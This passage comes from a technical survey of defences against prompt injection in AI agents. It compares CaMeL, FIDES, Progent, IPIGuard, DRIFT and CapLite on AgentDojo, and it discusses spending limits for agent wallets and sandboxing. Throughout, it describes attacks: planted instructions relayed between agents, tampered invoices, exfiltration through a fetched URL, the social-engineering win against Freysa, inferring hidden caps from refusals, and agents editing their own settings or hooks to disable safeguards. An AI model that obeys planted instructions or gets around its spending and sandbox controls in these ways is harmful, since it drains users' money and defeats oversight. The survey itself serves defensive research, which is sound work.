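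The attack did not change the programs that the orchestrator and the database agent ran. But the orchestrator pasted the summary into its message to the notification agent, which treats such messages as requests from its user. The notification agent's privileged model therefore read the planted instruction and wrote a program that included an extra email. A rule requiring trusted recipients might not have helped, because the outside address arrived in what looked like a trusted request.

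The multi-CaMeL extension sends instructions and untrusted values through separate channels and keeps the tags attached. Attack success on MultiAgentDojo fell from 0.2% to 0.0%. That improvement is small, so the demonstrated attack is a better reason to adopt the extension than the benchmark score. Multi-CaMeL completed fewer tasks, although the loss was modest for the strongest models.

### FIDES and information-flow labels

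Costa and colleagues at Microsoft developed FIDES at about the same time as CaMeL. Like CaMeL, it labels data and checks tool calls in code, but its model plans one step at a time instead of writing a whole program at the start. Microsoft has since released it as part of its Agent Framework.

Each FIDES label has two parts. *Integrity* is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and anything that depends on untrusted data is untrusted. *Confidentiality* is the set of permitted readers. The model's context also has a label, and one untrusted email would make the whole context untrusted. FIDES therefore hides a value in a variable whenever showing it would make the context's label more restrictive, and shows the model everything else.

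CaMeL relies mainly on two policies. The first allows a consequential action only if the decision to take it, and any argument that matters, came from trusted data. The second allows a message to be sent only if all its recipients are permitted to read its contents. Developers can require one or both, depending on the tool.

FIDES can handle tasks that depend on untrusted data by limiting how much of it the planning model sees. To check three emails for a meeting request, the planner can ask the quarantined model for a yes or no. One bit can't carry a planted instruction, so a policy may let the planner act on it. A second call extracts the details and puts them in the calendar without showing them to the planner. An attacker could still get a false meeting added. The planner can also read a hidden value in full, but its context then becomes untrusted and the policies block most consequential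 actions.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The attack counts below exclude cases that the benchmark misjudged, and the percentages show the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 0 | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
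| FIDES without policy checks | 21 | 64% | 50% | 65% | 64% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 0 | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

The zeros depend on the labels. Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, but nobody can label fields this way for attacks that haven't happened yet. A company that wrongly marks a field as trusted won't get the same protection.

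Averaged over the four suites, task completion fell from 84% for the ordinary agent to 50% for FIDES with policy checks. Some failures were intended, such as refusing to make a payment after reading an untrusted file. Others occurred because GPT-4o confused the variables. OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, used the variables better. Without policy checks, FIDES on o1 came within about 6 percentage points of an ordinary agent on o1.

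### Design patterns and the Rule of Two

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, who include three of CaMeL's designers, doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable safety guarantees with current language models. They advise developers to build narrower agents in which untrusted input, once read, cannot trigger any consequential action. They describe six design patterns for such agents and apply them to ten case studies, from a customer service chatbot to a software engineering agent.

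| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Tool results can't influence the agent |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes a list of tool calls before it reads any data | Change the content of a planned call |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer | Get a hostile document misclassified |
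| Dual LLM | Willison's two models | Change the values in variables |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program first, as in CaMeL | Change the text that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Influence the first action, but not the wording of the answer |

A customer service chatbot that only links to orders and settings pages can use the action selector and needs no tags. This takes much less work than CaMeL, but the chatbot can only take actions that its developer listed.

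Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a coarser guide that a developer can apply in minutes, before writing any policies. It lists three properties: the agent processes untrusted input, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate with the outside world. An agent should have at most two of these in any session unless a person supervises it or another reliable check is in place. Sending Bob his document involves all three, so under Meta's rule, it would need supervision or a check like CaMeL's.

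### CoDA and diffusion models

*Only What You've Signed Up For* (Cardei, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) describes CoDA, a system that applies the policy while the model generates the tool call. Most language models write one token after another, but a diffusion language model starts from a sequence of blanks or random tokens and revises the whole sequence over many steps. At each step, CoDA's code finds the parts of the draft that matter for security, such as the tool's name or the recipient, and restricts them to values the policy allows.

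At each step the model proposes a probability distribution p over tokens at every position. CoDA replaces p with the distribution q that satisfies

q = the member of F that minimises KL(q‖p)

where F is the set of distributions that comply with the policy and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. CoDA therefore changes the draft as little as the policy permits. If the user asks to share a report with Alice for viewing only, a planted instruction can't turn the call into one that gives a stranger editing rights.

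When the researchers supplied correct policies, no attack succeeded, including adaptive ones. Cardei and colleagues also had language models choose the policy from the user's request, and the protection then depended on how accurately the models chose.

CoDA doesn't need a complete program in advance, so its model can read a result and then decide what to do next. But it works only with diffusion models, and developers must be able to modify how the model generates text. A check on the finished tool call could enforce the same restrictions on recipients with any model, though it would refuse a bad call, whereas CoDA steers the model towards a permitted one. CoDA's policy also has to specify the permitted recipients. In the request about Bob's document, the user never gives an address, so the policy would have to get it from a source that Eve can't edit, such as the company directory.

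## Five enforcement systems tested on fifteen small models

CoDA's protection is only as good as the policy it receives, and most checks in code have the same limitation. Nobody can write a separate policy for every request a user might make, so several published systems have the agent's own model write it. Xu and colleagues tested how well small models do this by running four systems (CaMeL, Progent, IPIGuard and DRIFT) on 15 open-weight models. They compared these with their own design, CapLite, in which code derives the rules.

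Thirteen of the models have between 1.7 and 12 billion parameters, a size that suits agents running on a user's own device. The other two have 32 and 35 billion.

### What the model writes in Progent, IPIGuard and DRIFT

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy as a list of rules that allow or forbid a tool under conditions on its arguments. One rule might allow Slack messages only to Alice. Code compares every tool call with the rules and blocks any call that no rule allows. A model writes the first policy from the user's request, before the agent has read anything. After each tool call, the model sees the result, which may contain planted text, and can propose changes to the policy.

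Progent restricts these changes. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

so that it permits nothing new. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas can be true, makes the comparison. Any other change needs approval, from the user or from a rule the developer has set. Suppose the user asks the agent to do the jobs listed in an email. The first policy allows only a search for that email, and the agent needs approval before it can use the tools that the jobs require. Planted text can't add a permission silently, but the comparison doesn't help if the first policy is too loose or the user approves everything. *Progent*'s guarantee, as *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out, depends on a correct and complete policy.

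*IPIGuard* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has the model draw a graph of tool calls before it reads any results. The model can mark an argument as unknown and fill it in during the run. It can also add read-only calls, but code blocks new calls that would change anything. A planted instruction might still target a tool that is already in the graph, such as a payment, so IPIGuard lets the agent request the attacker's payment separately and returns a fake success message. The agent should then treat the instruction as done and fill in the user's payment correctly, but this last step relies on the model's behaviour.

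In DRIFT, a model writes the expected sequence of tool calls and a checklist for their parameters, such as Paris as a flight's departure city and London as its destination. If the agent departs from the sequence, read-only calls go through, but a model checks whether any call that would change or send something fits the user's request. Another model removes instructions that conflict with that request from tool results.

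In *DRIFT*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured what each part of their defense contributes on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini. The fixed plan alone cut attack success from 30.7% to 2.1%, but also cut benign utility from 64% to 43%. Letting a model approve departures from the plan raised utility to 58% and attack success to 5.4%. Also removing planted instructions lowered attack success to 1.4%, with utility at 57%.

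### How CapLite works

CapLite uses a model to plan and read, but code decides what the agent may do.

1. **Sort the tools.** Code looks at the first verb in each tool's name and description. Verbs such as "get" and "search" indicate a read-only tool, while "send" and "pay" indicate a *write tool*, which changes something or acts on the outside world. CapLite blocks any tool it can't classify.
2. **Sort the arguments.** Code separates free text, dates and times, and fixed options from the other arguments of write tools. The rest are *authority arguments*, which include recipients, accounts and amounts. A web address counts as one even in a read-only tool.
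3. **Commit the writes.** The model sees only the user's request and the tool descriptions. It plans up to ten calls, copying arguments from the request or leaving placeholders. No later step can add a write call or change the order.
4. **Read.** The model makes up to ten read-only calls and can choose each one in light of earlier results.
5. **Choose values.** Code extracts candidate values from the results. For an authority argument, it discards every candidate that doesn't appear in the request. The model picks from what remains, or replies that nothing fits or that the user should decide. It can't supply a value of its own, though it does write free text such as message bodies.
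6. **Check each write.** Code allows the call only if every authority argument exactly matches a value in the request or one the user has confirmed. An amount of 1 doesn't match a request for 100. The first refusal stops all remaining writes.

If G(q) is the set of values stated in request q, and C is the set of values the user has confirmed, every authority argument a in a completed write satisfies

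a ∈ G(q) ∪ C

The check has to treat each argument separately. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows why with two calls that send a message. In the harmless call, the user names the recipient and the text comes from a web page. In the attack, the page supplies both the recipient and the text. A monitor that judges the whole call without distinguishing its arguments must either block the harmless message or allow the attack.

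### A tampered invoice

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay £180 to account 4471 for the invoice in march.txt and to use the invoice number as the reference. An attacker has changed the account number in the file to 9902. The model plans to read the file and make one payment, with the account and amount copied from the request and a placeholder for the reference. The recipient is therefore already fixed when the agent reads the file. Even if the file also contains an order to pay account 9902, the agent can't add a second payment.

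Users often give less detail. If the request is "Pay the invoice in march.txt", the plan has placeholders for the account and the amount. Code finds 9902 and 180 in the file, but neither number appears in the request, so CapLite asks the user to approve them, as it would have for the genuine invoice. The user can catch the fraud by comparing the account with an earlier invoice, but if they just approve, CapLite pays the attacker.

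The other designs would handle this second request differently. IPIGuard fixes the number of payments at one, but the model takes the account from the file. Its fake success message doesn't help, because a changed number isn't an instruction. DRIFT's checklist could require the account to come from the invoice, but the changed account does come from there, so the payment would pass that check. Progent would need approval to add account 9902, unless its first policy already allowed payments to any account. CaMeL would also stop the payment under a policy that requires a trusted recipient.

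CapLite checks whether a payment amount exactly matches a number in the user's request, but not whether the user meant that number as a limit. Suppose the user writes, "Pay the March invoice to account 4471, up to £500". An honest invoice for £180 triggers a question, because 180 isn't in the request. If the supplier inflates the invoice to exactly £500, the amount matches and the payment goes through.

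### Results on AgentDojo

Xu and colleagues used AgentDojo's ready-made attack template, with the same small model in every role of each system. The table averages the results over the 15 models. Attack counts are out of 13,935 runs.

| System | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success | Successful attacks | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 59.4% | 50.2% | 16.66% | 2,322 | 28,000 |
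| Progent | 43.8% | 40.6% | 4.85% | 676 | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | 40.1% | 35.7% | 3.12% | 435 | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | 35.7% | 34.9% | 1.54% | 214 | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 27.2% | 0.14% | 20 | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 29.0% | 0.00% | 0 | 17,100 |

CapLite completes about as many tasks as CaMeL while using less than a fifth of the tokens. Under attack, it completes less than three-fifths as much useful work as the undefended agent.

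The more capable models lose much more benign utility than the average. It falls from 93.8% to 27.8% with Qwen3.5-9B and from 90.7% to 42.3% with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, but only from 17.5% to 11.3% with Qwen3-1.7B, the weakest model.

Xu and colleagues traced 43% of CapLite's failures on unattacked tasks to plans with wrong or missing writes. Unlike CaMeL's programs, CapLite's plans also can't repeat a step for each item in a list or branch on what the agent finds. Questions to the user, which the tests left unanswered and scored as failures, account for only 8 to 12%. That share would probably grow with a better planner, because many ordinary requests leave out a needed account number or address.

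### Why policies fail open and programs fail closed

A security system *fails open* if an error lets actions through, and *fails closed* if an error blocks them. Progent can fail open. If the model writing its policy omits a restriction on the recipient of a payment, the code will allow a payment to the attacker. CaMeL fails closed when the model writing its program makes a syntax error, because nothing runs and the user's task fails.

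Attacks got through Progent on 14 of the 15 models, IPIGuard on 13 and DRIFT on 11. With Llama-3.1-8B, more attacks succeeded under Progent (38) and IPIGuard (71) than with no defense (33). Progent's policies were also too strict in places. Depending on the model, they blocked between 25% and 77% of the write calls that agents attempted under attack. Some of those calls were the attacker's, but the fall in benign utility shows that the policies blocked legitimate work too.

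CaMeL let through 20 attacks, 17 of them with a single model. On eight models, though, more than 15% of runs ended without a working program, even though CaMeL gives the model up to ten chances to repair its code. On Granite-4.2-8B, the share was 68%.

The difference between policies and programs in these tests partly reflects who wrote them. CaMeL's designers wrote its policies by hand, and the small model wrote only the program. If the model had also written the policies, they would presumably have failed open too. Similarly, Shi and colleagues found that hand-written Progent rules blocked every attack on ASB, a second benchmark for agents.

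Larger models didn't clearly write better policies. Within the Qwen3 family, attack success under Progent rose from 3.0% with the smallest model to 14.2% with the largest, mainly because the larger agents were easier to hijack. Without a defence, the rate rose from 6.8% to 29.9%. Progent cut successful attacks by slightly more than half for both the smallest and largest models. Across all 15 models, Xu and colleagues found no significant link between a model's ability and how often its policies, graphs or programs failed, but 15 models are too few to rule out a moderate one. The newer Qwen3.6-35B-A3B did much better, with successful attacks falling from 211 to 22 under Progent.

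### Zeros that come from inaction

No attacks succeeded against DRIFT on four models, but it completed fewer than 10% of attacked tasks on each of them. On LFM2.5-2.6B, one of the four, the undefended agent completed 68% of attacked tasks, while the agent with DRIFT completed 5%. Excluding those four models raises DRIFT's attack success rate from 1.54% to 2.1%. CaMeL's attack success rate of zero on Granite-4.2-8B also results from the agent's inaction.

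In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) also say that in their test of Progent with a 7-billion-parameter model, the agent's ability to carry out the attacker's task limits how often attacks can succeed.

CapLite also made few writes, with at least one in only 24.4% of attacked runs. Its record of zero successful attacks is better supported, however, because Xu and colleagues also tested it with parts of the design removed. On eight of the models, 106 of 7,432 attacks succeeded without the final check, including some on every model. When the planner could add writes after reading tool results, 53 attacks succeeded. The models could therefore carry out attacks, and the code was stopping them.

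They also tried two attacks aimed at CapLite's design. In one, planted text told the agent to add a page's contents to the attacker's web address and open it. The agent needs only a read-only tool to do this, but the request delivers the page's contents to the attacker, much as the image address did in EchoLeak. The attack worked in 85 of 168 runs without a defence, 69 with IPIGuard, 21 with Progent and none with CaMeL or CapLite. An and colleagues had treated extra read-only calls as safe, but they are not safe if the tool can fetch an address chosen by an attacker.

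The other attack planted a record, such as a calendar entry, that matched the user's description of the real one. Xu and colleagues tested a looser rule that accepts such a match, but rejected the rule after 23 of 103 attacks succeeded. CapLite instead requires the user to state or confirm the record's identifier. None of 104 attacks worked against this requirement, but few people know the identifier of a calendar entry.

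### What CapLite leaves unprotected

CapLite restricts who receives a message but not what it contains. A planted instruction could make the agent send a colleague a false summary or a malicious link. It could also change the time of a meeting or the date of a payment, because dates aren't authority arguments.

An attacker can also manipulate the agent's final answer. In one Travel task, the attacker planted a sentence in a hotel review for the agent to repeat. The agent repeated it when undefended and also under Progent, IPIGuard and CapLite. The attack success rates above exclude such goals. That makes sense for a test of tool-call checks, but a user who books a hotel because of the planted sentence has still been misled.

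CapLite's rules for sorting tools depend on honest and conventional names. A language model independently labelled the 74 tools in AgentDojo and agreed with CapLite on which were read-only. Of 79 arguments to write tools, it labelled as sensitive 17 that CapLite treats as dates, times or fixed options. CapLite trusts tool descriptions, so it doesn't protect a company that installs a tool that a hostile supplier has falsely described as read-only.

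### How fair the comparison is

Xu and colleagues built CapLite and adapted the other four systems, so they had more reason to make their own perform well. They kept the other systems' algorithms and prompts, and repaired a part of DRIFT that broke when small models left out brackets. But they turned off the models' extended reasoning and limited most outputs to 2,048 tokens (8,192 for DRIFT). These settings might have hurt CaMeL's performance, because its model has to write a whole program.

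When An and colleagues ran IPIGuard entirely on Qwen2.5-7B, only one attack succeeded, a rate of 0.16%. In the comparison by Xu and colleagues, the rate was 5.8% with Qwen3-8B and 7.6% with Llama-3.1-8B. The models and AgentDojo versions differ, so the gap doesn't show that the adaptation of IPIGuard was faulty, but an independent rerun would be useful. All the results come from one benchmark, with one run per configuration. Xu and colleagues used its Workspace suite, which supplies most of the task pairs, to develop CapLite.

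More fundamentally, the rivals' designers built them for large models. An and colleagues state that IPIGuard needs a model with reasonably strong planning ability, and they recommend using a stronger model to build the graph. With GPT-4o-mini as the planner and Qwen2.5-7B doing the other steps, benign utility rose from 35% to 51%, but attack success also rose to 3.3%. Xu and colleagues' comparison doesn't include such mixed systems. They are a realistic option for many companies, but not for one that chose a small model to keep its users' requests on their own devices.

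### Progent on larger models

Progent's published results are much better than the 4.85% in the CapLite comparison. The table collects AgentDojo results from three studies. In each study, the same model ran the agent and wrote the policies.

| Study | Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, Progent | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | GPT-4o | 39.9% | 1.0% | 97% |
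| Li and colleagues | GPT-4o | 51.7% | 2.2% | 96% |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 30.7% | 9.4% | 69% |
| Xu and colleagues | 15 open-weight models | 16.7% | 4.9% | 71% |

Li and colleagues built DRIFT, a rival to Progent, but their GPT-4o result for Progent is close to the one its own designers reported. They attribute Progent's weaker result with GPT-4o-mini to the difficulty of deciding both when to change the policy and what the new one should allow. DRIFT's models only answer narrower questions, such as whether a call fits the user's request, and attacks on it succeeded less than 2% of the time with both GPT models. The studies aren't perfectly comparable. For example, Shi and colleagues excluded two attacks that only steer the agent towards a different legitimate hotel. Still, the results suggest that models become much better at writing policies somewhere above the range that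 Xu and colleagues tested.

Shi and colleagues got all their main results in a deliberately careless setting that approved every expansion of the policy. Attack success was 2.5% when the first policy stayed fixed for the whole run, and 0% when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion. The 0% result depends on a reviewer who never allows unrestricted payments and always recognises a malicious address. That reviewer would have few changes to check, since only 6% needed approval. Xu and colleagues don't mention an approval step in their version of Progent. If it had none, their 4.85% is for Progent without the safeguard that its designers added because they expected the model to make mistakes.

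## Spending limits the agent cannot read or change

In November 2024, the developers of Freysa, an AI agent, gave it control of a pool of cryptocurrency and invited the public to talk it into handing the money over. Players paid a fee for each message, and 70% of the fees went into the pool. The system prompt instructed the agent never to send the money, but no code outside the model enforced that rule. The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024) reports that 195 players had sent 482 messages by the time one player won the pool, then worth $47,316.05.

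The agent had one tool for approving a transfer and another for rejecting it. The winner posed as an administrator, told the model that the approval tool was for incoming payments, and then offered to contribute $100. The model called the approval tool, and the software sent the winner the whole balance. The false description of the tool made the payout look consistent with the model's rule, so the winner didn't have to persuade the model to drop the rule.

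Accounts of the fees differ. The Decoder reports that they reached $4,500 per message, but The Block gives that figure as a ceiling. A fee that starts at $10 and rises by 0.78% with each message reaches

10 × 1.0078⁴⁸¹ ≈ $420

by message 482. Willison, in *0xfreysa/agent*, gives a final fee of $444.36, which is close to this.

Freysa is a past case of direct injection, in which players typed their messages to the agent themselves. It is weak evidence of how companies protect real money. A payout limit in code would have made the game impossible to win, so its developers had good reason to leave one out. The prompt and source code were public, so the game didn't test whether hiding a rule helps.

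### Coinbase's agent wallets

Payment companies now offer wallets for agents, with spending limits set outside the prompt. One of several from Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, lets an agent pay online services through x402, a protocol for sending payment as part of a web request. The agent pays in USDC, a digital token pegged to the dollar. The user sets a maximum per payment and per session in the wallet's own interface. Coinbase's *FAQ* uses $0.05 and $5.00 as examples. According to Coinbase's *Agentic Wallet MCP Tools*, the agent can't change these limits, add funds or send money to an arbitrary address.

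The listed tools can show the agent its balance but not its limits. The agent does find out when a payment is too large, because Coinbase's *Make an x402 Request* says the agent will notify the user. None of these documents specifies which component compares the payment with the limit. If the check runs on the user's computer, an agent with broad access to that computer might be able to tamper with the check. The agent might also change the limits itself if it could operate the wallet's interface through a general screen-control tool.

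Coinbase lets anyone add an x402 service, so restricting the wallet to x402 services doesn't limit it to payees the user has approved. A fraudulent service could collect small payments, and x402 payments can't be reversed. The licence fee of a few dollars that Zscaler found on malicious websites would exceed the five-cent cap in the example, but a user who buys more expensive data will need a higher cap, which might allow the fee.

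Coinbase's *Agentic Wallet CLI* describes a second wallet, which can send money directly to other people. Coinbase keeps the wallet's private keys, the secrets that authorise transfers, on its own infrastructure. This matters as much as the spending cap, because an agent that held the keys could sign a transfer without the software checking the amount.

A third option, in Coinbase's *Spend Permissions*, is a limit enforced by a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain. The account's owner approves a permission that names a spender, a token, an allowance and a period, such as 10 USDC every seven days. If the allowance is A and the spender has already used s in the current period, a payment of v can go through only if

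s + v ≤ A

The spender can look up A and s and calculate how much is left, but it can't raise A. The developer still has to keep the owner's credentials away from the agent. In Coinbase's server examples, a few lines of code create a permission, so an agent that could run that code with the owner's authority could grant itself a larger allowance.

Coinbase also offers policies, which it checks on its own infrastructure in a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer isolated from its other software. Coinbase's *EVM Policies* includes a $100 limit on each transaction and lists of approved addresses. According to Coinbase's *policy engine* documentation, a rule matches only if all its conditions hold, and the first matching rule decides the outcome. Suppose a developer writes one rule that accepts approved recipients and another that accepts payments up to $100. A $5,000 payment to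 an approved recipient passes under the first rule, and a $50 payment to a stranger passes under the second. To require both conditions, the developer has to put them in the same rule.

### Signed mandates in Google's protocol

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, which develops authentication standards. AP2 records the user's authorisation in signed documents called *mandates*. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines a Checkout Mandate for what the agent may buy and a Payment Mandate for how it may pay. An *open* mandate sets conditions for a future purchase, and a *closed* one authorises a specific order.

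If the user is present, they approve the final order themselves. If not, the agent works from open mandates. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who wants two concert tickets as soon as they go on sale, for no more than $1,000. The purchase would run as follows:

1. The shopping agent drafts open mandates with the user's conditions, such as a budget and a list of allowed merchants.
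2. A *trusted surface*, which is a screen controlled by ordinary code with no language model involved, shows the conditions to the user. The user approves them, for example with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs the mandates.
3. When the tickets go on sale, the agent puts together an order, and the merchant signs it.
4. The agent signs closed mandates for that order with its own key.
5. The *credential provider*, which supplies the payment details, checks the payment against the user's signed conditions before it issues a payment token.
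6. The merchant checks the order against the signed Checkout Mandate, and its payment processor checks that the payment belongs to that order.

If planted text causes the agent to try to pay $3,000, the credential provider's code compares that amount with the signed budget of $1,000 and rejects the payment. The agent can't rewrite the budget, because the user's signature wouldn't match the altered mandate. AP2 requires these checks to run in deterministic code even if the merchant or credential provider uses a language model for other work.

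The agent knows the budget because it drafted the mandate. AP2's rules deal more with what other parties can see. The agent must show each checker only the conditions that checker needs, and the Payment Mandate goes to the payment companies instead of the merchant. This is sensible because a merchant who knew the user would pay $1,000 might charge that much.

AP2 has two weak points when the user is away. First, planted text that reaches the agent before the user signs could lead it to draft looser conditions, and the user would have to notice them on the trusted surface. Second, the agent might use the same open mandate for several orders. AP2 forbids this unless the previous attempt was rejected, but it makes the shopping agent responsible for complying, and that role is meant for a language model. A short expiry time helps (AP2's sample mandate lasts an hour), but it would be safer if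 the credential provider also kept a record of the mandates it had already accepted.

Base is a blockchain network that Coinbase developed. Its *x402 payments* describes a different arrangement, in which the assistant chooses a maximum for each payment and Base's software refuses to pay more. This protects the user if a service charges more than the assistant expected. But a hijacked assistant can choose a higher maximum, so the limit doesn't protect against hijacking unless the user also has to approve the payment.

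| System | Who sets the limit | What checks it | Can the agent read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coinbase's x402 wallet | The user | Not specified | No listed tool returns it |
| Coinbase's spend permissions | The account's owner | A smart contract | Yes |
| AP2 with the user absent | The user, by signing the agent's draft | The credential provider, for the budget | Yes |
| Base's x402 payments | The assistant | Base's software | Yes |

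These are the companies' own descriptions of how their systems should work. They don't include results from attacks, so they don't show how well anyone has implemented the designs.

### Five payments of £400

A cap on each payment does not limit the number of payments. Suppose code outside the agent refuses any payment over £500, and planted text leads the agent to make five payments of £400 in one day. All five pass, and the user loses £2,000.

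Now add a daily cap of £600. If S is the amount already spent that day, the code allows a payment of v only if

v ≤ £500 and S + v ≤ £600

| Payment | Cap per payment only | Daily total if allowed | With the daily cap as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| First £400 | Allowed | £400 | Allowed |
| Second £400 | Allowed | £800 | Refused |
| Third £400 | Allowed | £800 | Refused |
| Fourth £400 | Allowed | £800 | Refused |
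| Fifth £400 | Allowed | £800 | Refused |

Only the first payment goes through. The agent could still spend the remaining £200 in smaller amounts, so the user can lose £600 in a day. The daily cap would also block the second payment if the user had wanted to make both.

The spending total must be accurate whenever the code checks a payment. If two payments arrive together and the code checks both before recording either, both can pass even if together they exceed the limit. In *Why Your Agent Shouldn't Know Its Own Spending Limits*, PolicyLayer, which sells a gateway for checking tool calls, says the gateway can prevent this by reserving the amount against the daily total before it forwards the payment.

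A cap's effectiveness also depends on the period it covers. A £600 daily cap that resets at midnight lets an agent spend £600 just before midnight and another £600 just after. A rolling cap that counts the previous 24 hours prevents this. A cap per session, such as the $5.00 in Coinbase's example, is weak if the agent can reset the total by starting a new session. Caps over longer periods help against small payments repeated over many days, since a daily cap of £600 still allows £18,000 in a 30-day month. According to *custom policies* from Circle, the company that issues USDC, anyone setting a global limit must specify caps per transaction, day, week and month.

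The code also has to count every action that can lead to a payment. On many blockchains, an account can approve another party to withdraw tokens later, so a total of completed transfers only would miss the approval. Circle counts the full amount of an approval when the agent submits it.

### Whether hiding the limit helps

PolicyLayer argues that an agent should not know its limits or have access to them. Some of its argument, such as the warning that planted text can make an agent ignore a rule in its prompt, supports enforcing limits in code rather than hiding them from the agent.

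PolicyLayer's other arguments do concern secrecy. An agent that knows it may spend £50,000 a day might treat that as a budget to use up. After a refusal, it might split a £600 charge into two of £300 to get under a £500 cap. An agent that doesn't know the cap can't reveal it to someone who asks. These concerns are plausible, but PolicyLayer sells a gateway and gives no measurements to support them.

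The possibility that an agent will split a transaction is also a better reason for a cumulative cap than for hiding the limit, since an agent can try smaller amounts without knowing the threshold. PolicyLayer isn't consistent about secrecy either. One of its setup guides includes a sample refusal that gives a $500 limit on a single charge, and the guide mentions that the agent might then split the transaction.

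Hiding the cap from the agent could make the most difference when an attacker has to choose an amount, because the attacker would have to guess the cap. If the cap is in the agent's context, planted text can tell the agent to send the full amount it allows, so the attacker can collect the maximum from each agent without knowing any agent's cap in advance.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that agents' caps are spread evenly between £0 and £1,000, every agent obeys the planted text, and each makes only one payment attempt. With visible caps, the attacker collects £500 per agent on average. With hidden caps, the attacker has to demand the same amount x from everyone, and only agents with a cap of at least x will pay. The average payment is

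x × (1 − x/1,000)

which is highest at x = £500, where it comes to £250. In this example, hiding the cap halves the attacker's income. The advantage shrinks if agents retry with smaller amounts after a refusal, or if most caps are similar and easy to guess.

A developer shouldn't depend on the cap staying secret. In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learned how it worked, provided the key stayed secret. Security engineers apply the same principle to other systems. A spending cap is much easier to discover than a good key, which has far too many possible values to guess. Ten yes-or-no answers are enough to identify a cap in whole pounds between £1 and £1,000, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Every accepted or refused payment supplies such an answer, even if the refusal doesn't state the number. In *From Recon to Free Flights*, Amit (2026) uses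 a fictional travel agent to illustrate how outsiders can infer an agent's rules from its refusals, and concludes that back-end systems should check every request themselves.

Stopping the agent after a few refusals would slow this down and alert the user that something might be wrong. It would also interrupt an uncompromised agent that kept hitting a limit it could not read.

Hidden limits can also make an agent plan badly. Suppose a user asks for a train ticket and a hotel room, and the daily cap is £600. The agent buys a non-refundable ticket for £400, and the code then refuses £250 for the room. If the agent had known the cap, it could have looked for a cheaper combination or asked the user before buying anything. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry group, favours visible limits for a similar reason. It says an agent can compare a price with the user's budget and stop if the work costs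 too much, while the wallet still enforces the limit.

PolicyLayer, Coinbase, AP2 and the Agentic AI Foundation don't report any experiment comparing agents that can see their spending limits with agents that can't, so their documents don't show whether hiding the limits helps. The closest evidence comes from Prudentia, which knows its policies when it plans and required fewer approvals than the other systems. That favours letting agents see their limits, but Prudentia also differed from those systems in other ways.

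A useful experiment would enforce the same spending cap in code and vary whether the agent can see it. The code should refuse every payment over the cap in both versions, so the success rate of attacks attempting those payments would not show whether hiding the cap helps. Researchers would need to measure how much money attackers collect through payments below the cap and how many of the user's tasks the agent completes.

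Until someone measures this, a reasonable compromise is to give the agent a working budget, such as £450 for the trip, and enforce a somewhat higher cap in code. The agent can then plan around the budget, and the cap limits the loss if planted text leads it to ignore the budget.

### Settings files and network access

An agent that can edit the settings file containing its spending cap can raise the cap. If the payment code also keeps the day's total in a file the agent can edit, the agent can reset that total to zero. Security researchers have found similar flaws in coding agents, where planted text led an agent to change its own settings and switch off its safeguards.

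NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find weaknesses, wrote *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* about coding agents. The guidance's three mandatory controls apply just as well to an agent that can run commands and make payments.

| Mandatory control | What it would prevent in the payment example |
|---|---|
| The agent can't write to any of its configuration files | Raising a cap stored there or turning off the payment check |
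| The agent can't write files outside its working folder | Adding a command to a startup file that later changes the cap |
| The agent can't connect to unapproved network addresses | Sending a stolen payment key to an attacker |

The first control has to cover more than the file that contains the cap. Many agents read configuration files that define *hooks* (commands that run automatically when a certain event occurs) or specify how to start MCP servers. NVIDIA warns that these commands often run outside the *sandbox*, the restricted environment meant to contain the agent. An agent that can't edit the cap directly might therefore add a hook that edits it later. Configuration files inside the working folder need the same protection as the cap, even though the agent can freely change other files there.

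NVIDIA advises requiring users to edit configuration files by hand, with no option to approve a change through the agent's software, because someone who has approved dozens of requests that day may miss a dangerous one. The agent can write to other files outside the working folder if the user approves, except for files that the company has blocked outright. NVIDIA recommends asking for approval each time, because an attacker could otherwise reuse a permission that the user gave for a good reason.

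Circle confirms changes to spending limits with a one-time code sent by email. This prevents the agent from changing its own limits only if it can't read that mailbox. An office assistant that handles both email and payments might be able to request a higher limit and then read the code in the inbox.

NVIDIA also recommends enforcing these restrictions in the operating system. A monitor that checks tool calls can detect a call to run a script, but it may not detect the programs that the script launches. One of those programs could rewrite the settings file. An operating-system sandbox applies the same restrictions to every program inside it, however it started. The sandbox can have bugs, so NVIDIA suggests running agents in a virtual machine, which has its own copy of the operating system's core.

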